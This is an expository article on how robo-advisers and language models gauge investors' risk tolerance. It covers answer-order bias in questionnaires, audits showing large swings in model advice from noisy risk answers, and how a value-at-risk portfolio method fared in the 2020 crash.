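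Yan and colleagues also found a difference in how clients invested, though they could measure it less precisely. Among the 1,746 clients who bought automated portfolios during the trial, those who saw the boldest answers first put about 3,280 yuan more into the Aggressive strategy. The average purchase was 27,830 yuan. The true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large.

The same clients were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to buy an automated portfolio. The researchers suspect that some of them declined because they found the suggested strategies too risky. If so, a few clients noticed that something was wrong, but they could not have known why, since each person saw only one version of the questionnaire.

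The order of the answer options can affect even experienced investors' stated risk tolerance. A 2020 survey asked more than 3,000 members of an American investors' association, 92% of whom had been investing for over 20 years, how large a fall in a 100,000-dollar portfolio they could tolerate over a year. When 40% was the last option, 28% of people chose it, and when it was the first, 39% did. The order also affected answers about how long people planned to invest, but made almost no difference to answers to factual questions such as age and education.

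Facts about income and savings may therefore be more reliable than statements about feelings, which would be another reason to let capacity cap the result. This is a guess, because the survey did not ask about income or savings.

The bias from answer order is easy to reduce. Yan and colleagues suggest asking two questions about risk tolerance, one with the most risk-tolerant answer listed first and one with it listed last, and averaging the results. They also point out that a firm that earns more from risky products could exploit the bias by listing the most risk-tolerant answers first. The firm's records would then show that clients had asked for the risk.

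### One client, many portfolios

Outsiders can work out a firm's secret scoring rule by having a program fill in its online questionnaire thousands of times with different answers. Tertilt and Scholz did this in the spring of 2016 with 13 robo-advisers (seven German, three British and three American). Their program tried all combinations of answers, or a wide range of them, and recorded the resulting risk profile and recommended share of equities.

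Ross reports in a summary of the study that some firms asked questions that had no effect on the risk assessment. If such a question is about debts or savings, for example, the client may reasonably believe they have told the firm to be careful, even though their answer doesn't change the assessment.

Most of the questionnaires also fell short on Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well a set of questions hangs together. For questions on the same scale, it can be written as

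α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where k is the number of questions and r the average correlation between them. Researchers often want at least 0.7. With an average correlation of 0.3, four questions give 0.63 and ten give 0.81, so a short questionnaire can fail even if its questions are as good as those in a longer one. Robo-advisers tend to ask fewer questions than human advisers because they want to save the client's time.

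A questionnaire that covers both willingness and capacity to take risk can have a low alpha without being faulty, because the two differ and answers about them need not agree closely. But a firm that adds those answers into one total treats them as a single quantity, and the low alpha suggests that they measure more than one thing.

A larger test in Germany ran about 243,000 combinations of answers through 16 robo-advisers in June 2021. Twelve of the 16 offered ten portfolios or fewer. At 12 firms, the most influential question was about risk aversion, and hardly any firm's recommendations depended on more than three questions. Wealth had a statistically detectable influence at only three firms, and that influence was small. So at most of these firms, a client's savings did little to limit the risk in their portfolio, even if the questionnaire seemed to suggest otherwise.

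The most influential question differs from firm to firm. In *What Drives Robo-Advice?*, Scherer and Lehner ran 151,200 hypothetical investors through the questionnaire of one of the largest American robo-advisers. The client's goal and time horizon were the main influences on the recommended share of equities. If a client moved to that firm from a typical German one and gave the same answers, different answers could have the most influence on the recommendation.

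Results can differ widely between firms. In 2019 researchers tested three fictional investors on 53 platforms, 25 American and 28 German. All three were 48-year-old men who earned about $64,000 a year and were saving for retirement, with a horizon of three to five years. They differed in risk tolerance, investment philosophy and family situation.

| Invented investor | Average recommended share of equities | Lowest | Highest |
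|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Moderate | 56% | 14% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 73% | 18% | 100% |

On average, the platforms ranked the three clients correctly, recommending more equities to those willing to take more risk. But individual recommendations varied widely, with at least one platform putting all of the conservative man's money in equities and at least one putting in only 18% of the aggressive man's. Platforms that offered more equity funds recommended more equities. American platforms also recommended about eight percentage points more in equities than German ones, after allowing for such differences. The clients had stated no preference about the product range or the firm's home country.

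In the German test, the client's answers explained on average about 82% of the variation in each firm's recommendations. Across the 53 platforms, the client's risk profile explained only 28% of the variation. Robo-advisers apply their own rules consistently, but the rules differ between firms, and a client who uses only one firm has nothing to compare with the portfolio it recommends.

*Are Robo-Advisors Sufficiently Intelligent to Provide Suitable Advice to Individual Investors?* (2021), by the consumer group Better Finance, reports a similar spread. Mystery shoppers posed as a millennial and a baby boomer at 18 platforms in 11 countries. Some platforms offered the baby boomer a safety-first portfolio, while others offered one rated 9 out of 10 for risk. Only three of the 18 earned top marks for the suitability of their advice. The marks reflect Better Finance's own criteria, and the exercise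 did not set out to test whether the platforms broke the law.

The platforms' forecasts varied as widely as their portfolios. Expected growth for the millennial ranged from 1.90% to 11.69% a year. Over ten years, the lower rate would turn 10,000 euros into about 12,100 and the higher one into about 30,200. One portfolio with 51% in equities had more than twice the expected return of another with 90%. A forecast may therefore reflect the firm's optimism more than the portfolio's risk. The risk level of the recommended strategy would have been more useful to clients, but five of the 14 European platforms did not disclose it.

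### The firms' side

It is fair to compare robo-advisers with human advisers. Client characteristics such as risk aversion, wealth and time horizon explain only about 12% of the variation in human advisers' recommendations, and some of the rest comes from the advisers themselves. Haliassos, Kosyakova and Otter (2024) asked professional and lay advisers how much risk invented investors should take. The professionals responded more strongly than the lay advisers to the investor's characteristics, broadly in line with theory, but their own risk aversion and income also influenced their advice.

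A scoring program has no personal finances that could influence its advice. It also gives the same portfolio for the same answers every time, which a language model may not. Robo-advisers are cheap too. Better Finance found total yearly fees of 0.48% to 1.60% in Europe and 0.11% to 1.10% elsewhere, well below those of traditional advisers. Without a robo-adviser, people with small savings would often get no advice.

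Automation also helps people follow a plan. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) reports a ten-week experiment in which people in Britain divided an experimental fund of 50 pounds among several assets each week. Some invested alone, some received a program's advice, and others had a program that carried out its own recommendations unless they overruled it. By the last week, 38% of those investing alone had moved everything into cash, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those whose program acted by default.

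The researchers valued the benefit of the automatic version over investing alone at almost 7.50 pounds per person, a large gain on a fund of 50 pounds. They calculated this from certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that a person with a given attitude to risk would value as highly as an uncertain portfolio.

The benefit of following a robo-adviser depends on measuring the person's attitude to risk correctly. Lambrecht and colleagues measured each participant's risk preferences, then used them both to set up the program and to judge the results, so anyone who followed its advice did well by construction. They say that they studied an ideal robo-adviser and that real ones may not work this way. Their experiment is good evidence that a program carries out a plan better than most people do, but it did not test how often a commercial questionnaire leads to the right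 plan. If the plan is wrong, the same default keeps people in it.

Data from real accounts show similar benefits. In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, Rossi and Utkus (2020) studied people who had invested on their own before joining a large American service that combines a program with human advisers. After joining, they held less in individual shares and actively managed funds and more in cheap index funds. Their returns relative to risk improved, mainly because they took less risk. Most investors would welcome these changes, whatever their risk class.

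Firms can also point out that there is no agreed right answer. Economists disagree even about whether a longer time horizon justifies holding more shares. Paul Samuelson showed that it does not if returns in one year don't help predict returns in the next and people's attitude to proportional losses stays the same as they grow richer. Others argue that share prices partly recover after falling, which makes shares less risky over long periods.

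Theory can also lead to advice that few clients would accept. A young civil servant who dislikes risk might have 90% of their total wealth in the form of secure future salary. That salary behaves much like a government bond, so they could put all their savings into shares and still have only a tenth of their wealth at risk. A firm that recommended this would have trouble explaining it to the client, and perhaps to a court if shares then halved. Moderate portfolios and familiar rules of thumb are easier to defend, and clients may trust them more.

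Measurement error is another reason to offer only a handful of standard portfolios. If a questionnaire measures risk tolerance badly, portfolios finely tailored to the answers will mostly reflect noise. With fewer portfolios, one careless answer does less damage, unless the client's score is near the boundary between two of them.

These arguments partly explain why two competent firms might give the same person different portfolios. They do not account for the clients at the Chinese firm who moved up a class because the bold answers came first, since no theory of investment makes the order of a list relevant. They also do not explain why a firm would ask about savings and then ignore the answer. A client could detect either problem only by filling in the questionnaire again with the lists reversed or one answer changed, and few people do that when opening an account.

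## Language models as investment advisers

Many people now ask a chatbot how to invest instead of filling in a robo-adviser's questionnaire. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 952 American adults and found that 48% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

A language model generates a recommendation from whatever the client has written, without the fixed scoring table a robo-adviser uses. Even the model's developer can't look up how much a given answer affects the recommendation, so researchers have to estimate it by changing one fact about a client and asking for advice again.

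In October, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) varied the client's stated attitude to risk in *Same Person, Different Advice*. They used pairs of answers that real people had given to the same question at different times.

### The same person, asked twice

The US Federal Reserve interviewed a panel of households in 2007 and again in 2009. Both times, people chose one of four statements about how much financial risk they would take, from none to "substantial financial risks". In the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41% of respondents chose a different statement in 2009. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 would mean it didn't help predict it.

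The financial crisis of 2008 fell between the two interviews, so some people had good reason to change their answer. But they did not all move in the same direction, and the average rose only from 1.72 to 1.83 on a scale from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk). A smaller study in Basel and Berlin asked 171 people to rate their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and again six months later, with no crisis in between. Of these people, 36% changed their rating by at least two points. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, a little below the reliability of 0.61 that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated for questions of this kind.

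Bakshi and colleagues then had seven models from five companies advise 800 of the American households. Each prompt gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, followed by the risk question and one of the household's answers. The model replied with the percentage of the financial assets to hold in stocks. They submitted every household twice, once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, and changed nothing else in the prompt.

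| Model | Average change, all households | Average change where the answer differed | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The figures are percentage points of stock allocation. The first column includes the majority of households, whose answers stayed the same, so their two prompts were identical. When the answer changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points, far more than the random variation in the last column. Rewording the prompt made little difference, even when the new wording told the model it must act in the client's best interest.

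In a second test of how closely the models follow the answer, the researchers described 100 other households eleven times each, once with every rating from 0 to 10. Depending on the model, the recommended percentage in stocks was 48 to 72 points higher at a rating of 10 than at 0. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100, whatever their age or wealth. Based on what real households hold, the same 100 would have between 26% and 37% in stocks, depending on the rating. This comparison is rough because people often leave their portfolios unchanged for years, and some would benefit from changing them.

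Younger clients get the least stable advice. The average change was 20.4 points for people under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people change their answers more often, and the models also recommend a wider range of portfolios for them. At a rating of 10, the models recommended holding about 85% in stocks for people under 40 and about 55% for people over 60.

A client who asks once sees a single percentage and cannot tell that the neighbouring statement would have produced one 30 percentage points higher or lower. If the client then has an agent adopt the percentage as its limit on stocks, the program will enforce this accidental limit as strictly as one the client had carefully chosen.

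### How much weight one answer deserves

An adviser should respond to what a client says about risk, but how strongly should depend on how much of the answer reflects a lasting attitude rather than mood, wording or carelessness. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed to deal with imperfect test scores, offers a way to work this out.

Write a client's answer as

x = t + e,

where t is the true attitude and e is a random error. If someone answers twice and the two errors are unrelated, the answers have only t in common. The correlation between them then equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from attitude. This is the reliability, ρ, and in the American panel it is 0.47.

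The adviser also knows facts such as the client's age and income, which predict the answer to some extent. In the panel they explain a share R² = 0.21 of its variation. Facts can't predict random errors, so all of that 0.21 must belong to attitude. Once the adviser has taken the facts into account, 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 of the variation remains, and attitude accounts for 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26 of it. The weight that the rest of the answer deserves is therefore

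λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = 0.26 / 0.79 = 0.33.

If m is the answer that the facts alone would predict, the best estimate of the client's attitude is

m + λ × (x − m).

One client in the audit was 46 and had a high school diploma, a household income of $43,000 and financial assets of $37,000. The client chose "average financial risks", which is 2 on the four-point scale. Suppose people with this profile give an average answer of 1.8. The estimate of this client's attitude is then 1.8 + 0.33 × 0.2, or about 1.87. If the client had chosen 3 instead, the estimate would have been 1.8 + 0.33 × 1.2, or about 2.20.

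GPT-6.1 Sol changes its recommended stock allocation by 26.7 percentage points for each step in the answer, which moves about 9,900 dollars into or out of stocks for this client. If the model used the discounted estimate, each step would change the allocation by 8.8 points, or about 3,300 dollars.

The weight of 0.33 assumes that errors are unrelated to people's attitudes and to the facts in the profile, and that the retest correlation measures reliability. To judge the models by this weight, Bakshi and colleagues also had to assume that advice changes linearly with the answer, and that they could find out how a model would respond if it knew the client's attitude exactly.

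They tested this by adding a note saying that answers to the question are very reliable. Without the note, five of the models responded to the answer 96% to 100% as strongly as they did with it. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 89% as strongly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%. Test theory predicts 33%, so all seven models seem to treat an ordinary answer as nearly exact. However, some models may have ignored the note and discounted the answer in both cases.

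The assumption about the retest is also doubtful, because some people may have changed their minds between 2007 and 2009. If they did, the reliability of the answers is higher than 0.47, and they deserve more weight.

| Assumed reliability | Where the figure comes from | Weight on the answer | Models' movement compared with the discounted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | American panel, two years | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 times |
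| 0.57 | Basel and Berlin, six months | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
| 0.68 | Average for stated-risk measures in the same study | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| 0.80 | Higher than any single-question retest the researchers know of | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

By this measure, the models overreact at every plausible reliability, but the size of the overreaction is uncertain. If reliability is 0.80, Claude Sonnet 5.5's response would be close to correct. The benchmark also relies on each model's own judgment of how attitude should affect a portfolio without testing that judgment, so a model could pass and still give bad advice.

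### Steadying the advice

The easiest remedy is to warn the model. Bakshi and colleagues added a one-line warning that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The average change in advice fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The warning also made the models less responsive to clients' stated risk preferences. They now told clients who had said they would take no financial risk to hold 22% in stocks on average, up from 4%, and told those at the two highest levels of risk tolerance to hold 6 to 8 percentage points less. The models moved everybody towards a standard middling portfolio and gave more weight to age. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found something similar when they used prompts to make small open models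 more cautious or more daring. The models moved in the intended direction, but the prompts gave little control over how far.

More questions did not help much either. When the researchers added people's answers to three questions about specific investments, such as how likely they would be to put 10% of their income into a growth fund, the advice moved less. But it also differed less between people, by about the same proportion, and the average recommendation fell by 5.8 to 12.1 points. A set of questions designed to measure the same attitude might do better. In theory, three equally good questions with a reliability of 0.47 each would reach 0.73 together, but the researchers did not test such a set.

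The third remedy was to ask the client. For 200 of the households, the researchers showed the models the client's 2007 answer as the previous one, along with a new answer one step away. The client then got a fixed question about which statement described them now and whether any difference was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. In one version, the client replied that they had misunderstood and the old answer still held. In another, they said they had deliberately changed their mind. The researchers compared both versions with one in which the client gave the old answer again and confirmed it.

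| What the model received | Movement when the new answer was a mistake | Movement when the change was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer only | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| The new answer and the warning | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| The new answer, the question and the client's reply | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning halved both movements because it gave the model no way to tell a slip from a change of mind. The client's reply supplied that information. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well, so the benefit did not depend on a back-and-forth conversation.

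This is close to the best result that a clarifying question could produce, because the researchers wrote the replies and all of them were clear. No scripted client chose "uncertainty", one of the answers offered, but many real clients might. Ellis and Huang's participants could not reliably pick the agent that better predicted their own choices, so people may not always know whether they have changed their minds. The test also relies on an earlier answer, which a new client doesn't have. Even so, a question takes little effort and gives the client a chance to notice a mistake before it affects the portfolio.

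### Correcting clients or overriding them

Suppose a client says they will take no risk and the adviser puts 22% of their money in stocks. One answer is not enough to tell whether the client ticked the wrong box and the adviser corrected the error, or the client meant it and the adviser overrode them.

Those who favour discounting clients' answers can point out that an adviser can follow every answer closely and still fail to respect the client. Because 41% of people answer differently two years later, an adviser who does so is partly following chance. Errors towards too much or too little risk both matter. For example, a young person who ticks "no risk" after a bad week may miss decades of growth.

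The objection is that clients should be the ones to say how much risk they are willing to take. Age, income and wealth help show how much a person can afford to lose, but the formula also uses them to estimate how much the person is willing to lose, treating the client's own answer as less reliable than the average of similar people. If another client with the same facts as the 46-year-old answers 1, no risk at all, the discounted estimate is 1.8 − 0.33 × 0.8, or about 1.54, which is more than halfway to "average" risk. At 26.7 points per step, the client would hold about 14 points more in stocks than their own answer would give. This may be the best guess across many such clients, but some of them will in fact want no risk.

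Bakshi and colleagues leave open whether a firm should discount a client's answers. They prefer to collect more information, through follow-up questions or a record of past answers, so that the advice becomes steadier as the adviser gets to know the client. They add that a firm that does discount answers should do the arithmetic in its own software, where somebody can check it, and be able to explain it to the client. That is better than using a line in a prompt, which had unintended side effects.

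How far an adviser can reasonably discount a client's words depends largely on whether they describe a feeling or give an instruction. A rating of 4 out of 10 describes a feeling, and few people would insist on 4 over 5. "I can't lose more than 10%" is an instruction. If similar clients accept losses of 20% on average, giving this client's limit a weight of 0.33 would change it to 0.33 × 10 + 0.67 × 20, or about 17%. That figure is only an illustration, because the weight comes from a different question, but a rule set at 17% would permit losses the client expressly refused. Discounting seems reasonable for choosing a starting portfolio but hard to defend for setting a limit, unless the client sees the new number and agrees to it.

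### One answer among many facts

An adviser can also rely too heavily on an accurate statement of the client's attitude to risk while neglecting their debts, income or plans. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) measured how much the stated attitude counts compared with everything else in a profile. They invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75 and chose their characteristics so that age, income and savings were almost unrelated. In real data, older people tend to have more savings, so it is hard to tell whether a model is responding to age or savings.

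Four of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4, divided each client's money among 20 investment products. Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted these allocations from the profiles, and calculated the share s of its predictive power that came from each fact. They summarised the shares with a measure of concentration that economists use for market power:

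FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ².

FC would be 0.10 (10 × 0.1²) if ten facts counted equally, and 1 if only one counted. For GPT-4o's allocations to stocks, it was 0.78. Nearly all of that came from stated risk tolerance, which had a share of 88.2% (0.882² ≈ 0.78).

Ross and Lo estimate that risk tolerance accounts for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models. For stocks alone, the range of their per-model figures starts slightly lower.

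| Model | Weight of risk tolerance, no web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |

The models used other facts for other products. Whether a client was saving for education largely determined how much went into tax-advantaged accounts, and GPT-5.4's cash allocation depended most on the client's liquid assets. Income hardly mattered. Such an adviser might well give an adventurous portfolio to the student in the robo-adviser example, who enjoys risk but owes most of their savings in fees next year.

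The models almost never searched the web unless required to. Requiring them to search for interest rates and market conditions helped in some cases. In GPT-4o's decisions about cash, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82.4% to 42.1%. For stocks the effect was small, and in GPT-5.4 Mini the weight rose. Searching also spread each client's money across more kinds of product, but it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike from client to client, possibly because the searches led them to the same current products.

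Ross and Lo report that Fieberg and colleagues found the same reliance on risk tolerance across 32 models in 2025 and considered it broadly appropriate, since attitude to risk is central to portfolio theory. Ross and Lo reply that suitability standards also cover risk capacity, and that people overstate their tolerance when markets are rising and understate it after losses.

Their measure is informative, but a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice. The warning in the October audit shifted weight from the risk answer to age, which would probably have reduced the concentration, but it also moved clients who wanted no risk into stocks. The measured shares also depend on the mix of invented clients, so the same model could produce different figures with a wider range of incomes or fewer levels of risk tolerance.

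### Models and human advisers

Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Matthias Rumpf and others in which one language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to clients' declared risk tolerance as advice from professional and lay human advisers. The humans may have been discounting a noisy answer or simply not listening, so their weaker response doesn't show that they were more accurate.

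Another comparison seems to suggest the opposite. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models recommended one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most model configurations were more cautious than the advisers and less responsive to differences between clients. However, some newer models recommended riskier portfolios than the advisers did, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' recommendations.

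The two results may both be right, because the studies gave different information about their clients. An earlier version of the King's study (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025, *Financial advice behavior*) describes clients by details such as age, wealth, income, investment experience and lifestyle, and leaves the adviser to judge their attitude to risk. Models that follow a clearly labelled risk answer very closely may still be poor at inferring the same attitude from a description of someone's life.

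The human advisers with more stocks in their own portfolios tended to have clients with more stocks, and were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. Google's Gemini showed the same bias when the prompt included the adviser's personal details, but not when the researchers removed them. ChatGPT showed almost no such bias with or without those details.

King's College London projects that the most cautious model configuration would turn £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 for the average human recommendation. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300. These projections depend on assumed returns. The human advisers answered in late 2019 and early 2020, so market changes since then may explain some of the difference between their recommendations and the model's.

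An older comparison, summarised in the University of Zurich's *LLM's in Risk Profiling* (2025), found smaller differences. Thorsten Hens and Trine Nordlie had bankers at one Swiss bank rate ten client cases from 1 to 5 for risk. They put the same cases 16 times each to ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, both now several generations old. The bankers and the chatbots did not differ significantly in about half of the cases, and the bankers disagreed more among themselves. The chatbots tended to apply general rules and miss details that made a client unusual.

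### When the client mentions no risk at all

All of these tests gave the adviser a completed profile, but ordinary users supply much less. Choukhmane and colleagues asked participants to write the messages they would send to a chatbot, and the requests for investment advice averaged 27 words. Only 43% of people mentioned their attitude to risk anywhere in three messages, so the model has to assume a risk attitude for the rest.

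Language models differ in their default risk profiles. Cho, Bae and Kim, in *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), found that Gemini's default was moderately risky and very consistent, Llama's was more cautious, and GPT's was moderately aggressive and varied the most. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, reports a similar result across 21 countries. The advice varied with the model but hardly with the country, and the models did not account for the household's balance sheet even when the prompt included it.

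Details unrelated to risk can also affect the advice. Choukhmane and colleagues added "I am a man" or a similar label at random to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks for women. About a third of the overall difference between men and women came from the label alone, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote.

Most people in that survey would still be better off with the model's advice than with their current investments, at least by the standards of economic theory. If they followed it, nearly all of them would hold diversified stock funds and have a reserve of savings. This is a sensible default portfolio, and a client who never mentioned risk may be happy with it, but is unlikely to notice if it is wrong for them. Takayanagi and colleagues, in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), found that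 users seemed insensitive to the quality of a model's advice. They were more satisfied with an extroverted adviser, and trusted it more, even though its advice was worse.

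## A loss tolerance turned into a value-at-risk target

Most robo-advisers turn a client's loss tolerance into points and then ignore the percentage. At Scalable Capital, a German firm, clients chose a yearly loss figure, and a program bought and sold funds to keep the portfolio's forecast risk in line with that figure. This comes much closer than a scoring table to enforcing "I can't lose more than 10%," and there is a record of how it performed in the stock market crash of early 2020.

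In a white paper on its method, Scalable Capital (2018) describes 23 risk classes, named after loss figures from 3% to 25%. The firm asked clients about their goals, experience and ability to bear losses, then worked out the highest class that suited them. Clients could choose that class or any lower one. As with the lower-of-two rule, a client who could afford large losses but disliked them could still have a cautious portfolio.

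### What a 10% client accepts

The figure in the name of each class is a value at risk, a measure that banks use for their own trading. It is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a given probability over a given period. Scalable Capital set the probability at 5% and the period at one year. If R is the portfolio's return over the year, the value at risk V is the number for which

P(R < −V) = 0.05.

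Clients in the 10% class have therefore accepted that they will lose more than 10% in about one year out of 20. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such year in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40.

Over 20 years it is 64%. In reality, bad years may cluster, which makes a decade with none more likely, and also one with two or three.

An attentive client could notice this change of meaning, because the firm explained the one-in-20 figure and showed charts of likely gains and losses during sign-up. The client would find it harder to notice that value at risk puts no limit on the loss in the bad year. Suppose two portfolios each have 100 equally likely outcomes next year, and both lose more than 10% in exactly five of them. The first loses 10.5%, 11%, 11%, 11.5% and 12% in those five, and the second loses 11%, 12%, 14%, 18% and 30%. Both belong in the 10% class. The average loss across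 those five outcomes, known as the expected shortfall, is 11.2% for the first and 17% for the second.

Scalable Capital used expected shortfall to monitor portfolios and review past results, but not to set clients' limits. Expected shortfall is harder for clients to interpret than value at risk, and harder to test against past data because it depends on a few extreme years. The firm also argued that for a portfolio of ordinary index funds, expected shortfall is roughly proportional to value at risk, so both measures lead to the same investments. That may be a good reason not to set limits with it, but clients could still have used the number when choosing a class.

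A third measure is the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a high point. The white paper rates it as probably the easiest of the three for clients to understand. But it is very hard to forecast because it depends on a single worst episode, so the firm did not use it to steer the portfolios. The firm instead enforced the measure it could forecast, though drawdown was probably closer to what clients had in mind.

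Value at risk concerns only the result at the end of the year, so an account that falls by 25% in March and ends the year 8% down has stayed within a 10% limit. Past losses do not count against the limit either, because the firm's published formula restricts only the forecast loss from today's value. If an account of 10,000 euros has fallen to 9,200, the program still allows a forecast loss of 10%, which would take the account to 8,280, or 17.2% below where the client started.

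### How the program kept to the target

The program worked in a loop.

1. It estimated from past returns how strongly each fund was fluctuating and how closely the funds moved together.
2. It used these estimates to simulate up to 10,000 possible years for the portfolio. With 10,000 simulations, the loss that only the worst 500 exceeded was the forecast value at risk.
3. It compared this forecast with the client's figure.
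4. If the forecast was too high, it moved money into safer funds. Among the mixes that met the limit, it looked for the one with the highest expected return after trading costs, with a penalty for straying too far from the make-up of the world market.
5. If the forecast was well below the client's figure, it moved money into riskier funds.

The last step changes the meaning of the client's words again. "At most 10%" is a ceiling, and a client who says it may be happy with a portfolio that risks only 4%. The program treated 10% as a target, on the assumption that unused risk means forgone returns.

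The white paper's value-at-risk forecasts for US shares varied a great deal across the four dates below. The last column is a 10% target divided by the forecast, which is the most a client with that target could hold in US shares if the only alternative were riskless cash.

| Date | Forecast value at risk of US shares | Most a 10% client could hold in shares |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2000 | 34.1% | 29% |
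| 13 January 2009 | 52.7% | 19% |
| 24 March 2011 | 28.5% | 35% |
| 26 September 2014 | 27.0% | 37% |

The client's attitude to risk is the same in every row, but the permitted holding in 2014 is nearly twice that of January 2009. By that January, shares had already fallen a long way, and within two months they began a recovery that lasted for years.

The method makes the program sell shares after they fall. Suppose an account of 10,000 euros has a 10% target and the forecast for shares is 25%. The program puts 40%, or 4,000 euros, into shares. Shares then drop by 20%, the account falls to 9,200 euros, and the forecast doubles to 50%. The limit on shares is now 20% of the account, or 1,840 euros, so the program sells 1,360 euros' worth at the lower price. A program that keeps a fixed mix, like the Chinese firm's, would buy shares at this point.

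| What shares do next | Account if the program sells | Account if the client holds on |
|---|---|---|
| Return to their old price | 9,660 | 10,000 |
| Fall by another 20% | 8,832 | 8,560 |

The sale saves the client 272 euros if the fall continues and costs 340 if prices recover before the program buys back. It usually buys back late, because the estimate relies on past returns. A simple formula that banks have long used updates the estimated size of daily swings, s, like this:

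new s² = 0.94 × old s² + 0.06 × (latest daily return)².

Squaring makes a 5% rise count as much as a 5% fall, so a sharp recovery keeps the estimate high. Even if prices then stop moving, s takes about 22 trading days to halve. Scalable Capital's models were more elaborate and could ignore some short-lived jumps, but a model that responds only after a jump has persisted is slower to react to lasting jumps.

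### The crash of 2020

Denmark's Saxo Bank ran a portfolio called Stronghold on similar principles. *Stronghold EUR update* (Garnry, 2020), an account of the crash by the bank's chief investment strategist, reports that the model had sold all its shares in February and entered March with the most defensive portfolio in its history. It still sold all its corporate bonds and most of its inflation-linked bonds on 16 March, then its covered bonds, which are backed by mortgages, two days later. It made the second round of sales outside the normal schedule because the estimated risk was too far from the target.

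Buyers were scarce by then, and at one point the corporate bond fund traded 5.7% below the reported value of its bonds. The average gap between buying and selling prices for the inflation-linked fund peaked at 3.1%. Garnry writes that the choice was between paying these costs and breaching the risk budget, and that the budget "is most important at all times".

Stronghold lost 6.5% in March, compared with 3.7% for its benchmark, a fixed mix with 35% in shares. World shares rebounded by 18% towards the end of the month, but Stronghold held none, and 80% of its money was in euro government bonds with at most three years to run. Stronghold was built to limit losses and had avoided the fall in shares after February, but it still lost 8.6% over the first quarter, compared with 7.1% for the benchmark. Garnry noted that it would do better than the benchmark if shares fell again, a reasonable expectation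 at the time.

The designers had tested the model on the 2008 crisis, but in those simulations different kinds of investment never moved together as closely as they did in March 2020, when even gold fell along with shares. When everything falls at once, diversifying reduces risk less than the model assumed, and the only way to return to the target is to sell nearly everything.

The available figures for Scalable Capital's 2020 returns disagree. Evergreen's *Wertsicherungsstrategien im Vergleich*, a white paper from a competing robo-adviser, estimates that the 20% class fell by about 30% from its peak, nearly as much as the 34% fall in world shares, and finished the year down 0.4%. Alby (2021), a customer who published the returns on his accounts, reports losses of 10.45% for the same class and 3.55% for his account in the 10% class. World shares gained 6.3% in euros that year, according to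 Scalable Capital (2025).

The firm's results help to choose between the two figures, although they run from April to March. Scalable Capital's *Dynamisches Risikomanagement (VaR)* (2024) gives the following returns after costs for the median portfolio in each class.

| Year to 31 March | 3% class | 10% class | 20% class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | +1.0% | +3.5% | +4.1% |
| 2020 | −1.7% | −5.8% | −15.8% |
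| 2021 | +1.7% | +10.3% | +18.9% |
| 2022 | −4.1% | +2.1% | +5.8% |
| 2023 | −7.6% | −9.6% | −9.2% |
| 2024 | +3.5% | +6.7% | +10.8% |

From April 2019 to March 2021, the 20% class gained 0.1% in total (0.842 × 1.189 = 1.001). That period covers all of 2020, the last nine months of 2019 and the first three of 2021. If the class lost only 0.4% in 2020, it gained only about 0.5% over the other twelve months. If it lost 10.45%, it gained about 12% over those months. World shares rose by about 30% in 2019 and again in 2021, and Alby's account gained 14.26% in 2019, so his 10.45% loss fits the company's data much better. The exact figure for the class remains uncertain, because his is only one account and results vary with the timing of deposits and trades.

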